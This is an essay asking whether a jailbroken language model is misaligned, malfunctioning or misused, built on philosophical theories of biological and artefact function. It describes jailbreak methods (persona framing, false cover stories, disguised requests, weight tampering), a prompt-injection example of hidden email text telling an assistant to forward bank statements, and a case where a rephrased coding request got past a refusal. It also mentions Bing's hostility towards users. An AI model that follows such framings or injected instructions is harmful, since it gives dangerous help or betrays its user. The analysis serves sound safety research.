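# Is a jailbroken AI model misaligned, malfunctioning or misused?

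## What a jailbreak is and the three ways to describe it

A jailbreak is an input or alteration that an adversary uses to get an AI model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The term mostly applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot for working instructions for making a poison gas, and it refuses. The same person asks again, now claiming to be a chemistry teacher who needs the procedure for a lesson on laboratory accidents, and the chatbot writes it out. Only the wording of the request has changed, not the person's goal or the model.

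People describe what goes wrong in a jailbreak in three ways. Some say the model is misaligned, meaning roughly that it aims at something other than what its developer intended. Others say it is malfunctioning, like a lock that opens when someone rattles it. A third group says the model is working reasonably well and the person is misusing it.

Users began sharing such tricks on social media as soon as ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to *Jailbroken* (2023), an early paper on why safety training fails. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported on the people who had taken up jailbreaking as a hobby. Some models have since become much harder to jailbreak. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological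 or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the group ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) for less than an estimated $14,000. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers elsewhere have got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

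### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next small piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. At this stage the model has not been trained to refuse anything, so it will continue any text. If it is given the opening of a chemistry manual, it writes more of the manual.

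The developer then trains it on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that language models can continue any input, but that OpenAI has tuned its own on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant.

Refusal training is part of this second stage. The model answers many requests, some of them harmful. People or other models grade the answers, and the training rewards the model for declining the harmful requests. Each reward shifts the weights a little, making such refusals more likely. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses the example of a request for help making a bomb, where hard safety boundaries should override the user's wishes. The same training rewards helpfulness, and it does not reliably remove what the model learned earlier about chemistry, so that knowledge can remain in the same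 weights as the habit of declining to share it.

When users find a way around the habit, developers often train the model again. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) described how OpenAI did this in ChatGPT's first months. OpenAI had one chatbot try to force another out of its usual constraints, then added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it would learn to ignore them.

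Many developers now also surround the trained model with separate software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block the model from answering when a request or an output looks dangerous. Users can trick these too, and Anthropic also calls that jailbreaking. But tricking a classifier shows a weakness in the classifier, not whether the model would have refused on its own, and reports of jailbreaks do not always make clear which of them failed.

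### The people involved

The developer is the company that trains the model. An operator is a business that builds a product on it, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. OpenAI's documents call the operator the "developer". The user types the requests. Third parties are everyone else whose words reach the model, such as the sender of an email that the user asks it to summarise.

OpenAI ranks these parties' instructions by authority, with its own fixed rules at the top, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text and web pages have no authority of their own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar but looser order for Anthropic's models and attaches responsibilities to it. Anthropic is "ultimately responsible" for the model, while operators, by accepting Anthropic's usage policies, take on responsibility for appropriate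 use on their own platforms. So when the self-described chemistry teacher gets the recipe, the model has gone against the wishes of at least two parties and granted those of one, and much of the argument over the word "misaligned" depends on this conflict.

### Four types of jailbreak, and one thing that is not quite a jailbreak

MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attackers' methods, describes a jailbreak in its entry *LLM Jailbreak* as an adversary inducing a model to "ignore, circumvent, or override its safety/alignment behaviors and/or guardrails" and so getting outputs that the model is "intended to withhold". This definition is useful because it doesn't favour one of the three descriptions. It includes an adversary, which fits misuse, an intended behaviour that fails to occur, which fits malfunction, and a mention of alignment, which fits misalignment. It covers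 changes to the model as well as clever prompts. For its severity scale, Anthropic defines jailbreaks more narrowly as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which leaves out tampering with the model.

Most of the strategies that MITRE lists fall under four types. In persona framing, the adversary gets the model to answer as a character without its usual limits. The poison-gas seeker would ask the model to give the recipe as a character who never refuses. Persuasive reframing gives the harmful request a false story or an innocent-seeming purpose. The chemistry teacher is an example, as are requests presented as fiction. A disguised request puts the harmful content in a form that the model does not recognise as harmful, such as code or a less common language.

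In weight tampering, by contrast, the adversary changes the model's internal numbers, for example by further training, until it stops refusing. The blunt request for the recipe then works without a story or disguise. This requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens models whose developers publish them. MITRE notes that people share models altered this way in public collections online.

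The fit is imperfect because MITRE also lists slow escalation over many turns, which does not always involve a persona or a false story, and strings of apparent nonsense found by computer search that no human reader would call persuasive. These strings matter later in the argument because it is hard to say that they deceive the model about anything.

Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking. A third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while serving someone else. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on attackers who plant them in websites and emails. For example, a user might ask an assistant to sort the morning's mail, and one message might contain hidden text telling it to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. The user is the victim and has done nothing wrong, and the developer did not train the model to refuse to forward documents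 in general. The model's mistake is following the wrong person's instruction. Askell and colleagues address this by asking the model to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, never as commands. Jailbreaking and prompt injection wrong different people, although a third party can combine them by hiding a jailbreak in a web page.

### The three verdicts

On the first verdict, the fault is in the model's aims. The developer wanted a model that would not help people make poison gas, but training produced one that declines when the request looks a certain way. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that safety training taught the model something that produces refusals in familiar cases but is not the simple rule against helping people do serious harm. "Inner" misalignment means that the aim a model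 has picked up differs from the one its training was meant to instil. A model can be misaligned in this sense without scheming. *The Alignment Problem In Context* (2023) extends the problem of alignment to any system whose behaviour is flexible enough for people to steer it towards a set of norms, including today's language models. Competing definitions of misalignment differ on how much of an "aim" a model must have and whose intentions set the standard.

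The second description is that the model malfunctioned, which makes no claim about its aims. A smoke alarm that stays quiet when smoke builds up slowly is faulty, and we can say so without attributing aims to it. Similarly, the developer built the model to refuse certain requests, and it failed to refuse one of them. This description is attractive because it assumes little about the model. But it requires a standard for what the model is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do, and the source of that standard is less obvious for a system that nobody wrote line by line than for a smoke alarm.

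The third verdict is that the user misused the model. The person who posed as a teacher lied to get a weapon recipe, against the developer's known wishes, and deliberately using a system to cause harm is misuse in the ordinary sense. In its mild form, this verdict is compatible with either of the others, because a user can do wrong even when the model is also misaligned or malfunctioning. The disputed, strong form is that the user's wrongdoing leaves no failure in the model to explain, just as a kitchen knife used in a murder is neither broken nor pursuing the wrong goal.

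OpenAI's *Model Spec* sorts risks in nearly the same way, into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The poison-gas case seems to belong under harmful instructions, where the assistant causes harm simply by doing what a user says. Hidden instructions on a website appear under misaligned goals, because the assistant that follows them pursues an objective the user never gave it. In both cases an outsider's words get the model to do something its developer did not want, but OpenAI separates them mainly by whether the model was serving its user.

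### An argument from ChatGPT's first months

The dispute goes back to the early ChatGPT period, when a LessWrong post, *Stop calling it “jailbreaking” ChatGPT*, objected that the word suggests a true and dangerous character locked up behind a polite one. The post argued that the model has no true character. It can produce every sort of voice found in its training text, and later training merely made one careful assistant the easiest to reach. A commenter who largely agreed went further and said such a model should be called "misaligned". Nothing in the model changes when someone "jailbreaks" it, the commenter argued, so the bad behaviour was available all along, and the word wrongly implies that the person who exposed it did something unfair. A commenter on another post, *ChatGPT’s Misalignment Isn’t What You Think*, also called the model misaligned, on the grounds that OpenAI tried to stop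 ChatGPT from saying certain things and failed, and that a gap between what a developer tries to make and what it gets is an alignment failure.

An opposing LessWrong post from the same period argued that such exploits are techniques for misuse and not evidence that the model itself is misaligned, since clever users engineer them and the model does not drift into the behaviour by itself. The post added that people rarely expect a product to resist its owner, and nobody expects it of kitchenware. Humans fail this test too, since con artists regularly talk decent people into acting against their values. On this view, a grandmother who fell for a con artist would still be aligned.

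One commenter asked whose wishes a jailbroken model is misaligned with. The user who wants a bomb recipe and gets it has no complaint, but the company that tried to make the model unwilling does. Another proposed judging a model by how much effort it takes to make it misbehave. By that measure, a grandmother who turns violent at a mild insult is a violent person, but one who turns violent only after someone drugs her is not. Commenters on the post also agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 turned hostile towards users who had not been trying to provoke it, came closer to a real alignment failure than anything a determined user could trick a model into producing. They disagreed about whose wishes count and how much resistance it is fair to expect from a model. Hardly anyone disputed what the models did, so more transcripts of successful jailbreaks would not have settled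 either question.

The argument continues in the comments on the more recent post about inner misalignment. One commenter replied that many jailbreaks work by telling the assistant a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do. The commenter described an assistant that falls for such a story as gullible but "still aligned."

### What hangs on the answer

In June 2026 the choice of words affected a whole product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards. Willison, citing the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had seen the report, writes that Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and that the researchers then did further work by hand. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos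 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationalities. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

As in the poison-gas case, the model refused a request and then complied when it was reworded. Moussouris nevertheless called this "the model working as intended", since defenders need insecure code fixed. Misuse is a poor description too, because nobody involved meant any harm. If anything went wrong, it may have been the first refusal.

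The right fix depends on which description is correct. If the model's aims are at fault, the remedy is to train it differently, since blocking one phrasing leaves those aims unchanged. If the model is malfunctioning, a safeguard outside the model may be a good fix, and it makes sense to give outsiders a way to report faults, as AI Frontiers urges. If the user is the problem, the developer should watch for abusers and shut them out. Anthropic combined these approaches. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more innocent coding requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had already required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks.

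The diagnosis also affects who gets blamed, although the law has its own rules for assigning blame. The government directed its order at the developer, Anthropic, which complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, since it suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak.

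Counting every successful jailbreak as an alignment failure will make misalignment look widespread, while classifying them all as misuse may make it look almost absent. Anthropic's draft severity scale avoids this choice by measuring what an attacker gains. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, "Informational", whatever the model did.

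## Functions acquired by selection, and whether trained refusal has one

Calling a jailbroken model faulty requires a standard for what the model is supposed to do. Biologists have the same difficulty with organs. Nobody designed the heart or wrote down what it is for, yet doctors say that a heart that can't pump blood is failing. They wouldn't call a heart faulty merely for beating too quietly to hear. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over why pumping is the heart's function and making sound is not, and the most influential answer appeals to the heart's history of selection. Refusal training also selects some behaviours over others, so a trained refusal might have a function in the same sense.

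### Functions as selected effects

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a two-part formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why people have noses. Wright meant the formula to cover organs, tools and everything else with a function, and critics attacked it for that breadth. Later philosophers kept the basic idea but required that X be there because it was selected for doing Z.

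Neander (1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Her full definition is about bodies and genes. On this definition, a part's function is to do whatever parts of its type did to help an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, where that help caused selection to favour the genes behind the part.

Ruth Millikan wanted a notion of function that would also cover tools, words, customs and learned behaviour. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes, roughly, two ways a thing can get a function. It may be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist partly because they did. Or it may have what Millikan calls a "derived" function, which comes from something else that has the function and normally performs it by producing things of this kind. *Biofunctions* (Millikan 2021) adds that a copied thing's lineage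 must also have won out over actual competitors because of the effect in question. Without this condition, every stage of a repeating cycle would have a function simply because it helps bring about the next round.

All these accounts imply that something with a function is supposed to do something, but only in a weak sense. Millikan insists that a proper function is a norm only in the sense that things can depart from it. Saying that something has a proper function is not praise, since even a tapeworm's hooks have one, which is to grip the gut.

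### Having a function without performing it

A can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener, and its function is still to open cans. The function of a diseased heart is still to pump. Any theory of function therefore has to explain how a thing can have a function that it doesn't, and perhaps can't, perform. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) describes this as a litmus test that philosophers have sometimes applied to such theories. The paper divides malfunction into dysfunction (not doing the job) and misfunction (doing it with bad side effects).

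A broken can opener's resemblance to working ones isn't enough to show that it has their function, because, as Millikan points out, a piece of driftwood can resemble an oar without being one. Nor can we identify a thing's function by what most things of its type succeed in doing, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate even though that is what they are for.

According to selected-effect theories, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. It exists because ancestral hearts pumped, and its failure doesn't change that history.

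Robert Cummins gave a very different account in 1975, in which functions explain how a system works, not why its parts are there. The analyst picks something the whole system can do, such as a washing machine's capacity to clean clothes, and breaks it down into simpler things that the parts do. A part's function is whatever it contributes to that capacity. A part doesn't need a purpose to have a function, so clouds have the function of producing rain within the water cycle.

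Millikan accepts this as a second, legitimate sense of "function" but stresses how much it leaves to the analyst. The analyst must decide which capacity to explain, since the washing machine can also rattle the dishes in the cupboard, and which inputs to allow. The manufacturer had ordinary dirty laundry in mind, but nothing in the machine itself rules out clothes soaked in wet tar.

On Cummins's account, a part's function is something the part can actually do. If a heart has a hole in the wall between its chambers and is too weak to keep its owner alive, it lacks the function of circulating enough blood, so it doesn't malfunction. Cummins accepts this result and denies that a theory of function has to allow for malfunction.

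Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the historical theories fail the test too. They sort things into kinds by function, so that a heart is a heart because of what hearts successfully did in the past. Davies objected that an item that can't pump lacks the property that makes something a heart, so it doesn't belong to the kind and can't malfunction as a member of it. The philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that an item's structure also helps determine which kind it belongs to. Millikan's definition suggests another reply. For her, something is an ear because it descends from ears that heard, and a deaf ear meets that condition as well as any other. Davies's argument works best against theories that, unlike Millikan's, make present ability the test of membership.

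### Normal conditions, the frog and the cuckoo

A thing can also fail at its function when nothing is wrong with it. Millikan considers a mouse called Amos, who runs away from cats, but not under water, without oxygen, or just after swallowing cyanide. The normal conditions under which he would run away are hard to define. They can't be the conditions in which he works properly, because "working properly" is what we are trying to explain. They can't be average conditions for mice either. If every other mouse were in outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Amos would explode there instead of running away. Nor can they be ideal conditions, because a mouse's ideal conditions would not include cats.

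Millikan concludes that normal conditions are historical. They are the conditions in which the behaviour of an animal's ancestors brought the benefits that explain why the animal behaves the same way. Where those conditions are missing, a sound animal can fail. One of her examples is the grey squirrel's zigzag run, which is good for escaping a heavier predator but bad for escaping a car.

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually food. It will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. The frog is still working properly, because its eyes and tongue are doing what its ancestors' did, even though this object isn't edible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an actual malfunction, in which frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

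The cuckoo exploits smaller birds, such as the reed warbler, by laying its egg in their nests. The cuckoo chick hatches, pushes out the warbler's eggs and gapes for food, and the warbler feeds it, even when the chick has grown much larger than its foster parent. Feeding whatever gapes in the nest helped the warbler's ancestors to raise young because the open mouth nearly always belonged to their own chick. When the mouth belongs to a cuckoo, the feeding fails to raise any warblers. The parent is healthy but has made a mistake, in the ordinary sense of taking one thing for another. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* treats such mistakes as a subject in their own right, which biologists and philosophers have often overlooked.

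However, cuckoos are a regular hazard, and in some host species selection has favoured birds that recognise foreign eggs and throw them out. The function of this ability is to deal with cuckoos. If such a bird accepts an egg of a kind that its ancestors reliably rejected, a cuckoo's involvement doesn't excuse the failure, because circumstances no longer count as the wrong ones once selection has prepared an animal for them.

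### The accounts applied to refusal

Wright, Millikan, Neander, Cummins and Davies developed their arguments about organs, animal behaviour and ordinary machines. Applying those arguments to a language model's refusal training is new, and they might not accept it. The model's disposition to refuse, together with whatever in the weights produces it, is what may have a function.

Cummins's account is the easiest to apply. Suppose an engineer wants to explain how a model refuses to give out a poison-gas recipe, and finds that one part of the network responds to signs of danger and another turns that response into a refusal. On Cummins's account, those are the parts' functions. Now suppose the request comes from someone claiming to be a chemistry teacher, the first part doesn't respond, and the model writes the recipe. If the engineer counts the teacher's story as an allowable input, the model's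 capacity to refuse is less reliable than people hoped. If the engineer excludes such stories, the episode is irrelevant to the capacity under study. Neither choice makes the model faulty. The engineer could also analyse the model's capacity to be jailbroken and assign functions to the parts that contribute to it, much as a biologist can analyse how an organ contributes to a disease. That would be useful research, but it can't support the claim that the model malfunctioned.

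Neander's definition, read strictly, doesn't apply, because a language model has no genes and no ancestors that reproduced. Wright's formula applies easily, since the disposition to refuse exists because refusing earned reward, and the disposition produces refusals. Millikan's account applies if training is selection in her sense.

### Is reward-driven training selection?

There is a good case that refusal training is a selection process of the kind that creates functions. During training, the model may answer the same harmful request many times, sometimes refusing and sometimes complying, and the graders reward the refusals. Refusing and complying compete, and refusing persists because of the effect it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental content lists several philosophers who already accept that such processes create functions, including David Papineau, who appeals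 to learning, and Fred Dretske, who appeals to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things are retained and others are not, as happens with structures in a developing brain. Refusal training is hard to distinguish from this kind of selection.

The first objection to saying that trained refusal has a function acquired by selection is that Millikan's first route to a function requires copying. Training alters a single set of weights in place, and there are no parent refusals with offspring. Training isn't blind either, because the program calculates which way to shift each weight to make rewarded answers more likely. This is closer to sculpting clay than to choosing which puppies to breed. Developers may also train the model to imitate refusals written by people, and a refusal learned that way need not have succeeded at anything beforehand.

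The objection about blindness seems weak. Wright and Millikan require that a thing be there because of what it or its forerunners did. They don't require random variation or rule out deliberate selection. Millikan says that a collie's herding behaviour has the function of helping with sheep because people bred collies for it. The lack of copying is a more serious objection, but it may apply to only part of the process. A developer can compare several versions of a model, release the one that does best in tests, and copy its weights onto many computers. The released copies then descend from a version that beat its competitors partly by refusing well, much as collies descend from dogs that people bred for herding.

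Explaining how imitated refusals could have a function requires Millikan's other category, derived functions. Philosophers disagree about how widely these apply. Garson has objected that the traditional theory can't give new functions to traits that arise within one animal's lifetime. Roloff replies in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that this objection misreads Millikan.

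Her example is the young sea otter, which learns from its mother what to eat. Selection gave otters a learning mechanism whose function is to produce a taste for whatever the mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, her pup's taste for them has the derived function of getting it to eat them, even if that particular taste has no selection history of its own.

*Rethinking Biological Functions* raises a similar difficulty, that a newly invented gadget can have a clear function even though no process of selection has favoured it. Millikan would say that the gadget gets its function from its maker's purpose, even if it is a can opener that works on a new principle and has never opened a can.

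So a trained refusal very probably has a function, whether from selection or from its developer's purpose, but these two sources may give it different functions. A function from selection depends on what actually earned reward, while a function from the developer's purpose depends on what the developer was trying to achieve. The difference rarely shows in everyday use, but it can show when someone jailbreaks the model.

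### Broken, or in the wrong circumstances?

Suppose for now that the function of trained refusal is the one the developer would name, to refuse harmful requests. When a jailbroken model complies, its trained refusal has failed to perform that function. As the warbler's case shows, this failure is not enough to show that anything in the model is defective.

Weight tampering is the closest match to the brain-damaged frog. The adversary has altered the mechanism itself, and the model now complies with requests that the original would have refused. Davies's objection also has some force here. If further training has removed the disposition to refuse entirely, it is odd to say that the model's refusal is malfunctioning, because none is left. Following Millikan, one could reply that the altered model descends from one that refused, much as a deaf ear descends from ears that heard. Either way, the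 damage happened after the model left its developer, so it is poor evidence that the original was faulty.

Persuasive reframing and disguised requests are more like the cuckoo. The model learned to refuse in conditions where harmful requests mostly looked harmful, just as the warbler's ancestors fed their young in conditions where an open mouth in the nest nearly always belonged to a warbler. A false story or an unfamiliar code breaks the link between being harmful and looking harmful. The strings of apparent nonsense that defeat some models don't fit either animal very well. They are closer to Dretske's example of sea bacteria that steer by internal magnets. The earth's magnetic field normally leads these bacteria down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive, but someone holding a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bar magnet acts on the same mechanism that normally guides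 them, and it doesn't have to look like anything in particular to do so.

These comparisons favour the model only while the attack is new to it. Developers often train a model on attacks that have succeeded against it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. After such training, a familiar persona or cover story is among the conditions in which refusal was rewarded, and a model that still falls for one resembles a warbler that accepts an egg its ancestors would have thrown out. "Malfunction" seems a fair word for this failure, because training prepared the model for those circumstances. Whether a jailbreak reveals a defect therefore depends partly on the model's training history, and when two models give the same answer to the same prompt, one may be malfunctioning while the other is not.

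### What was refusal selected for?

All of this assumed that the function is to refuse harmful requests, but the history of training may not support that description over another. Suppose that all the harmful requests in training were blunt, named dangerous substances and gave no respectable reason for asking. A model that refused harmful requests would then have earned the same rewards as a model that refused requests with those features, so training would have selected equally for "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests that look like the training cases".

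The supposed chemistry teacher's request is harmful but doesn't look like the training cases. On the first description, a model that hands over the recipe has failed to do its job, but on the second it has done its job, because this wasn't the sort of request it was there to refuse. The problem concerns what the training rewarded. Research on goal misgeneralisation addresses a later question, which is what aim the model itself acquired.

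Jerry Fodor raised the same problem about frogs. If all the flies in a frog's pond are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things there are flies, then catching one is exactly as useful as catching the other. We could say the frog's detector is for flies or for small, dark, moving things. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it makes an error under the first description but not under the second. Fodor concluded that if we can pick whichever description we like, nature has not settled what the detector is for.

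Unlike a pond, a developer can address this by training the model on harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful ones that sound innocent, and rewarding it for telling them apart. That rules out the cruder versions of "looks like the training cases", but not every version. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, and jailbreaking is often a search for a case where those rules give different results.

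Better examples do not resolve a second difficulty, which is that selection can favour a trait for a whole chain of effects, none of which is obviously its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose altered blood took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, which made them healthier and better at having young. Refusal also had a chain of effects. The model picked up a pattern in the request and declined, the graders approved, and the developer got a safer product. The function of refusal could therefore also be to win the graders' approval. If the teacher's story would have fooled the graders too, a model that believes it is doing just what earned reward.

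Philosophers have proposed ways of settling what the frog's detector is for, and these give different answers when applied to refusal. Neander argues that selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system never had. A frog's eyes do not respond to nutrition, so on her view the detector's function is to detect something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, if nothing in the model ever responded to more than surface wording, then the function of its refusals was only to respond to that wording, and the jailbroken model performed that function. But Neander also allows that a system can respond to one thing as a means of responding to another, as eyes respond to light in order to respond to objects. If a model used wording as a guide to harm, its refusals would have the broader function of responding to harm.

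Millikan asks instead what explains the ancestors' success. Ancestral frogs prospered because the small, dark things they swallowed were food, so the frog's signal means "food here". Likewise, developers want refusals because they withhold help from people who would do harm. That favours the broader function, which the jailbroken model failed to perform, even if nobody had prepared it for the conditions in which it failed. Critics complain that Millikan's method makes descriptions too specific. The frog's ancestors prospered only when the fly carried no infection and no crow stood nearby, and it is odd to include all that in what the frog's signal means. Critics could make the same complaint about refusals, which earned reward only when the graders judged the harm correctly.

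Millikan adds that we should describe a function in the most general way that fits the explanation of how it works. Fruit flies that live under great heat for many generations develop thicker skins. Those skins would keep out cold by the same principle, so their function is insulation, not just protection from heat. This rule seems to favour "refuse harmful requests" over a description tied to the training cases, but Millikan makes an exception where no general principle lies behind the results. An adding machine that works by general rules has the function of producing sums, whereas one that looks up each answer in a huge table has no general principle behind its answers. A model that refuses after working out what a request could lead to is like the rule-based machine, and a model that refuses because a request resembles remembered examples is like the one with the table. We can't tell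 which kind of model we have from the list of rewarded answers, so we would have to look at how the model produces them.

Dretske's magnetic bacteria show the same ambiguity, since their magnets may be for finding low-oxygen mud or merely for following the magnetic field. He suggested that a creature has a definite target if it can keep learning new ways to detect that target, because then no fixed list of cues captures what it is tracking. Other philosophers dispute this. If he is right, his suggestion supports the broader description of refusal only indirectly. A model whose weights stay fixed after release learns no lasting new signs of harm, but a developer that collects each new jailbreak and trains on it does. The developer's growing list of examples is united by harm rather than by any particular wording, so the definite target belongs more clearly to the developer and the model together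 than to the model alone.

Some philosophers accept the ambiguity. Daniel Dennett finds it harmless in simple animals, and Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness, like the lack of a sharp line between a hill and a mountain. If they are right, and if refusal is as simple a case as the frog's, the training history may not determine whether a particular jailbroken model malfunctioned. The developer can still say what it meant the model to do, and that would settle the question if an artefact's function comes from its maker's intentions even when the rewards didn't fully match them.

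## Malfunction in artefacts and software, applied to a jailbroken model

Philosophers of technology often judge what an artefact is supposed to do by its maker's purpose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise holds that an AI system's function is roughly what its designers intend it to do, and that the system malfunctions when it fails to do that. The philosopher Beth Preston gives intentions a smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she traces an artefact's proper function to a history of people reproducing such things for what they do, and argues that people's intentions are also products of that history. On either view, an artefact malfunctions only when it fails to perform its proper function, so a telephone that slides across the floor when used as a doorstop is not malfunctioning.

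An artefact can fail at its function without being defective, like the warbler that feeds a cuckoo. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (Baker 2009) gives the example of a car that won't start because it is out of petrol.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues offer definitions for telling these cases apart. They distinguish a type, such as a model of camera, from a token, an individual camera of that model.

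A token dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the engine but fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel, so it is less reliable than a normal motor. A cracked windscreen wiper moves every time but leaves streaks, so it is less effective. A cheap dart gun that often misses isn't dysfunctional if it hits as often as other guns of the same type. A ballpoint pen whose design makes it write badly on most paper isn't dysfunctional either, because it writes as well as any other pen of that type.

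A thing can also do its job and cause harm in the process, which Floridi and colleagues call misfunction. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer. A token misfunctions if using it has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of the same type don't have. Often the cause is a part that dysfunctions. For example, a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide still heats water, but it probably has a seal that no longer keeps the gas in.

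A whole type of artefact misfunctions if using artefacts of that type typically has a side effect that is a reason not to use them, and a comparable type could in principle do the same job without it. One manufacturer sold a gas oven without an adequate heat shield underneath. The oven cooked food properly and none of its parts had stopped working, but it scorched the kitchen floor.

The condition about comparable types separates this oven from an ordinary petrol car. Pollution is a reason not to drive, but Floridi and colleagues did not count it as misfunction, because drivers had no alternative that was about as useful and available without extraordinary effort. They thought people might start to call it misfunction as cleaner cars became common.

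### Justified expectations and reasons not to use something

Floridi and colleagues take the idea of justified expectation from Preston, who wrote that judgements about malfunction imply "a justified expectation of capacity or disposition". These judgements depend on what a thing would do in suitable circumstances, which one occasion may not show. A sound anti-aircraft missile can miss its target, and a missile built to hit slow aircraft isn't faulty if it can't catch a modern jet. Similarly, a single transcript of a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of a malfunction. The attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts in a test that produce the forbidden output, is better evidence of the model's disposition.

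People often say that a machine "ought to" work, although machines have no duties. In *The normativity of artefacts*, Franssen takes this to mean that the speaker is justified in expecting the machine to work. The justification may come from evidence, such as the testing that went into the design, or from a promise by the maker, seller or repairer.

Franssen also defines a malfunctioning drill as one whose features give people a reason not to use it for drilling. They may still have a reason to use it for something else, just as a burnt-out iron makes a good paperweight. This definition helps answer the objection that a user who wants a bomb recipe and gets it has no complaint. A burglar has no complaint about a lock that opens at a touch, but the burglar isn't using it as a lock, and anyone who wants a lock has a reason to buy a different one. Similarly, a company that wants an assistant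 to refuse dangerous requests has a reason not to choose one that complies whenever a user claims to be a chemistry teacher.

These reasons are practical rather than moral. Franssen remarks that killing one's neighbour is wrong regardless of the quality of the knife. Calling a jailbroken model faulty therefore doesn't excuse the person who jailbroke it.

Floridi and colleagues think Franssen's definition is too broad, because it would count a normally working car as malfunctioning when pollution gives people a reason not to drive it. Counting only decisive reasons would exclude a car with a horrible squeal, which has something wrong with it even if its owner keeps driving. Franssen accepts some vagueness. A computer with a virus is malfunctioning for someone who can only run the programs that came with it, but works as reliably as ever for someone who knows how to remove the virus. Similarly,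 a model that can be jailbroken with cover stories might be a faulty product for a shop that relies on it alone, but an acceptable one for a company that adds its own classifiers.

### The argument that software cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues also argue that software can hardly malfunction. If they are right, "malfunction" may be the wrong word for what happens in a jailbreak.

The argument starts from the fact that all copies of a program contain the same instructions. Two screwdrivers from the same factory can differ, because one may have a flaw in its metal. But if only one copy of a program misbehaves, the cause must be something other than its instructions, such as a scratched disc, a broken cooling fan or a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run. No copy is therefore less reliable than one would expect of its type, so no copy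 dysfunctions.

A copy of a program also cannot misfunction by itself, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the update had this flaw, which its designers had introduced.

That leaves type misfunction. One word processor might restart whenever someone switches from a left-to-right language to a right-to-left one and indents the text, while a comparable one doesn't. Floridi and colleagues allow that the first misfunctions in a loose sense, but they trace even this to a design mistake. They also imagine a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because the programmer wrote it wrongly. In their view, we should judge each copy by the function its code actually has,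 which is addition, so the program works and the programmer made the mistake.

In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about computers in general. Hardware problems and programming errors occur, but neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction.

A user who asks this program for two times three and gets five may not care whether the program or its design is at fault. The program can also be judged against its specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes Raymond Turner's idea that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If the two don't match, we correct the system, whereas we would correct a description that didn't match the system. A program that adds is therefore incorrect if its specification was for multiplication, even if it follows its own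 code exactly.
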